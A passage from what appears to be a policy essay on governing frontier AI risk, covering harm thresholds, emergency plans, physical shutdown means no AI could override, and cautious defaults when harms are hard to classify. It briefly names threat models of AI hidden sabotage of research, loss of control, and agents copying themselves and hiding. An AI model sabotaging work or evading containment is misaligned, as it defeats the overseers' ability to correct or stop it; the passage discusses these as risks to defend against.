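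| Help with a biological weapon | A threshold, with no release until the safeguards are adequate | An emergency plan with the police and health authorities |
| Hidden sabotage | A threshold for relying on AI research, and independent checks | A return to trusted versions, and repetition of suspect work |

Under this design, a good emergency plan must never justify relaxing a threshold for irreversible harm. The developer has to pass the preventive test first, but it still needs the plan because a threshold can fail. This would remove much of the incentive to cite resilience as a reason to proceed. It would also prevent a developer with strong filters from deciding that it needs no plan for a jailbreak.

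Sometimes the developer or a government can make an otherwise irreversible harm recoverable. Gruetzemacher suggests giving people a physical means, which no AI system could override, of shutting down energy infrastructure. This wouldn't prevent a loss of control, but it might make regaining control possible, though extremely damaging. Keeping a powerful model on the developer's servers has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the developer can still change or withdraw it.

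### What if nobody knows which kind of harm it is?

Many harms don't fit neatly into one group. A hospital can recover from a cyber attack that disables its billing system, but patients may die if the attack also disables life-support equipment. A sensible default is to require the developer to show that all five conditions hold. If it can't show that staff would notice a failure, for example, it should assume they wouldn't. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability.

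This default will sometimes be wrong, and caution has drawbacks. Restricting open models, for example, would make it harder for researchers with little money to study and adapt AI. But the two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a delay would cost $300 million, while mistaking an irreversible harm for a recoverable one could cause $3 trillion in damage that the delay would have prevented. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above one in 10,000, so experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 0.1% should both support it.

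As with the harm limits themselves, a developer shouldn't be the only one to decide which group a harm belongs to. An outside body could make that decision and set a date to review it. A clear decision may be useful even if it is imperfect. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who didn't know where the danger point was invested too little to avoid a catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

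The decision will also need to change as models and defences do. An intrusion that a developer can contain today may be impossible to contain once agents can copy themselves and hide. Toner notes that new techniques could suddenly make public models much better at hacking, so a release that seemed harmless may become dangerous after the developer has lost control of it. Conversely, if hospitals repair the software flaws that a model can exploit, they may become able to recover from an attack with that model, and the developer would then have a good reason to ease its restrictions.
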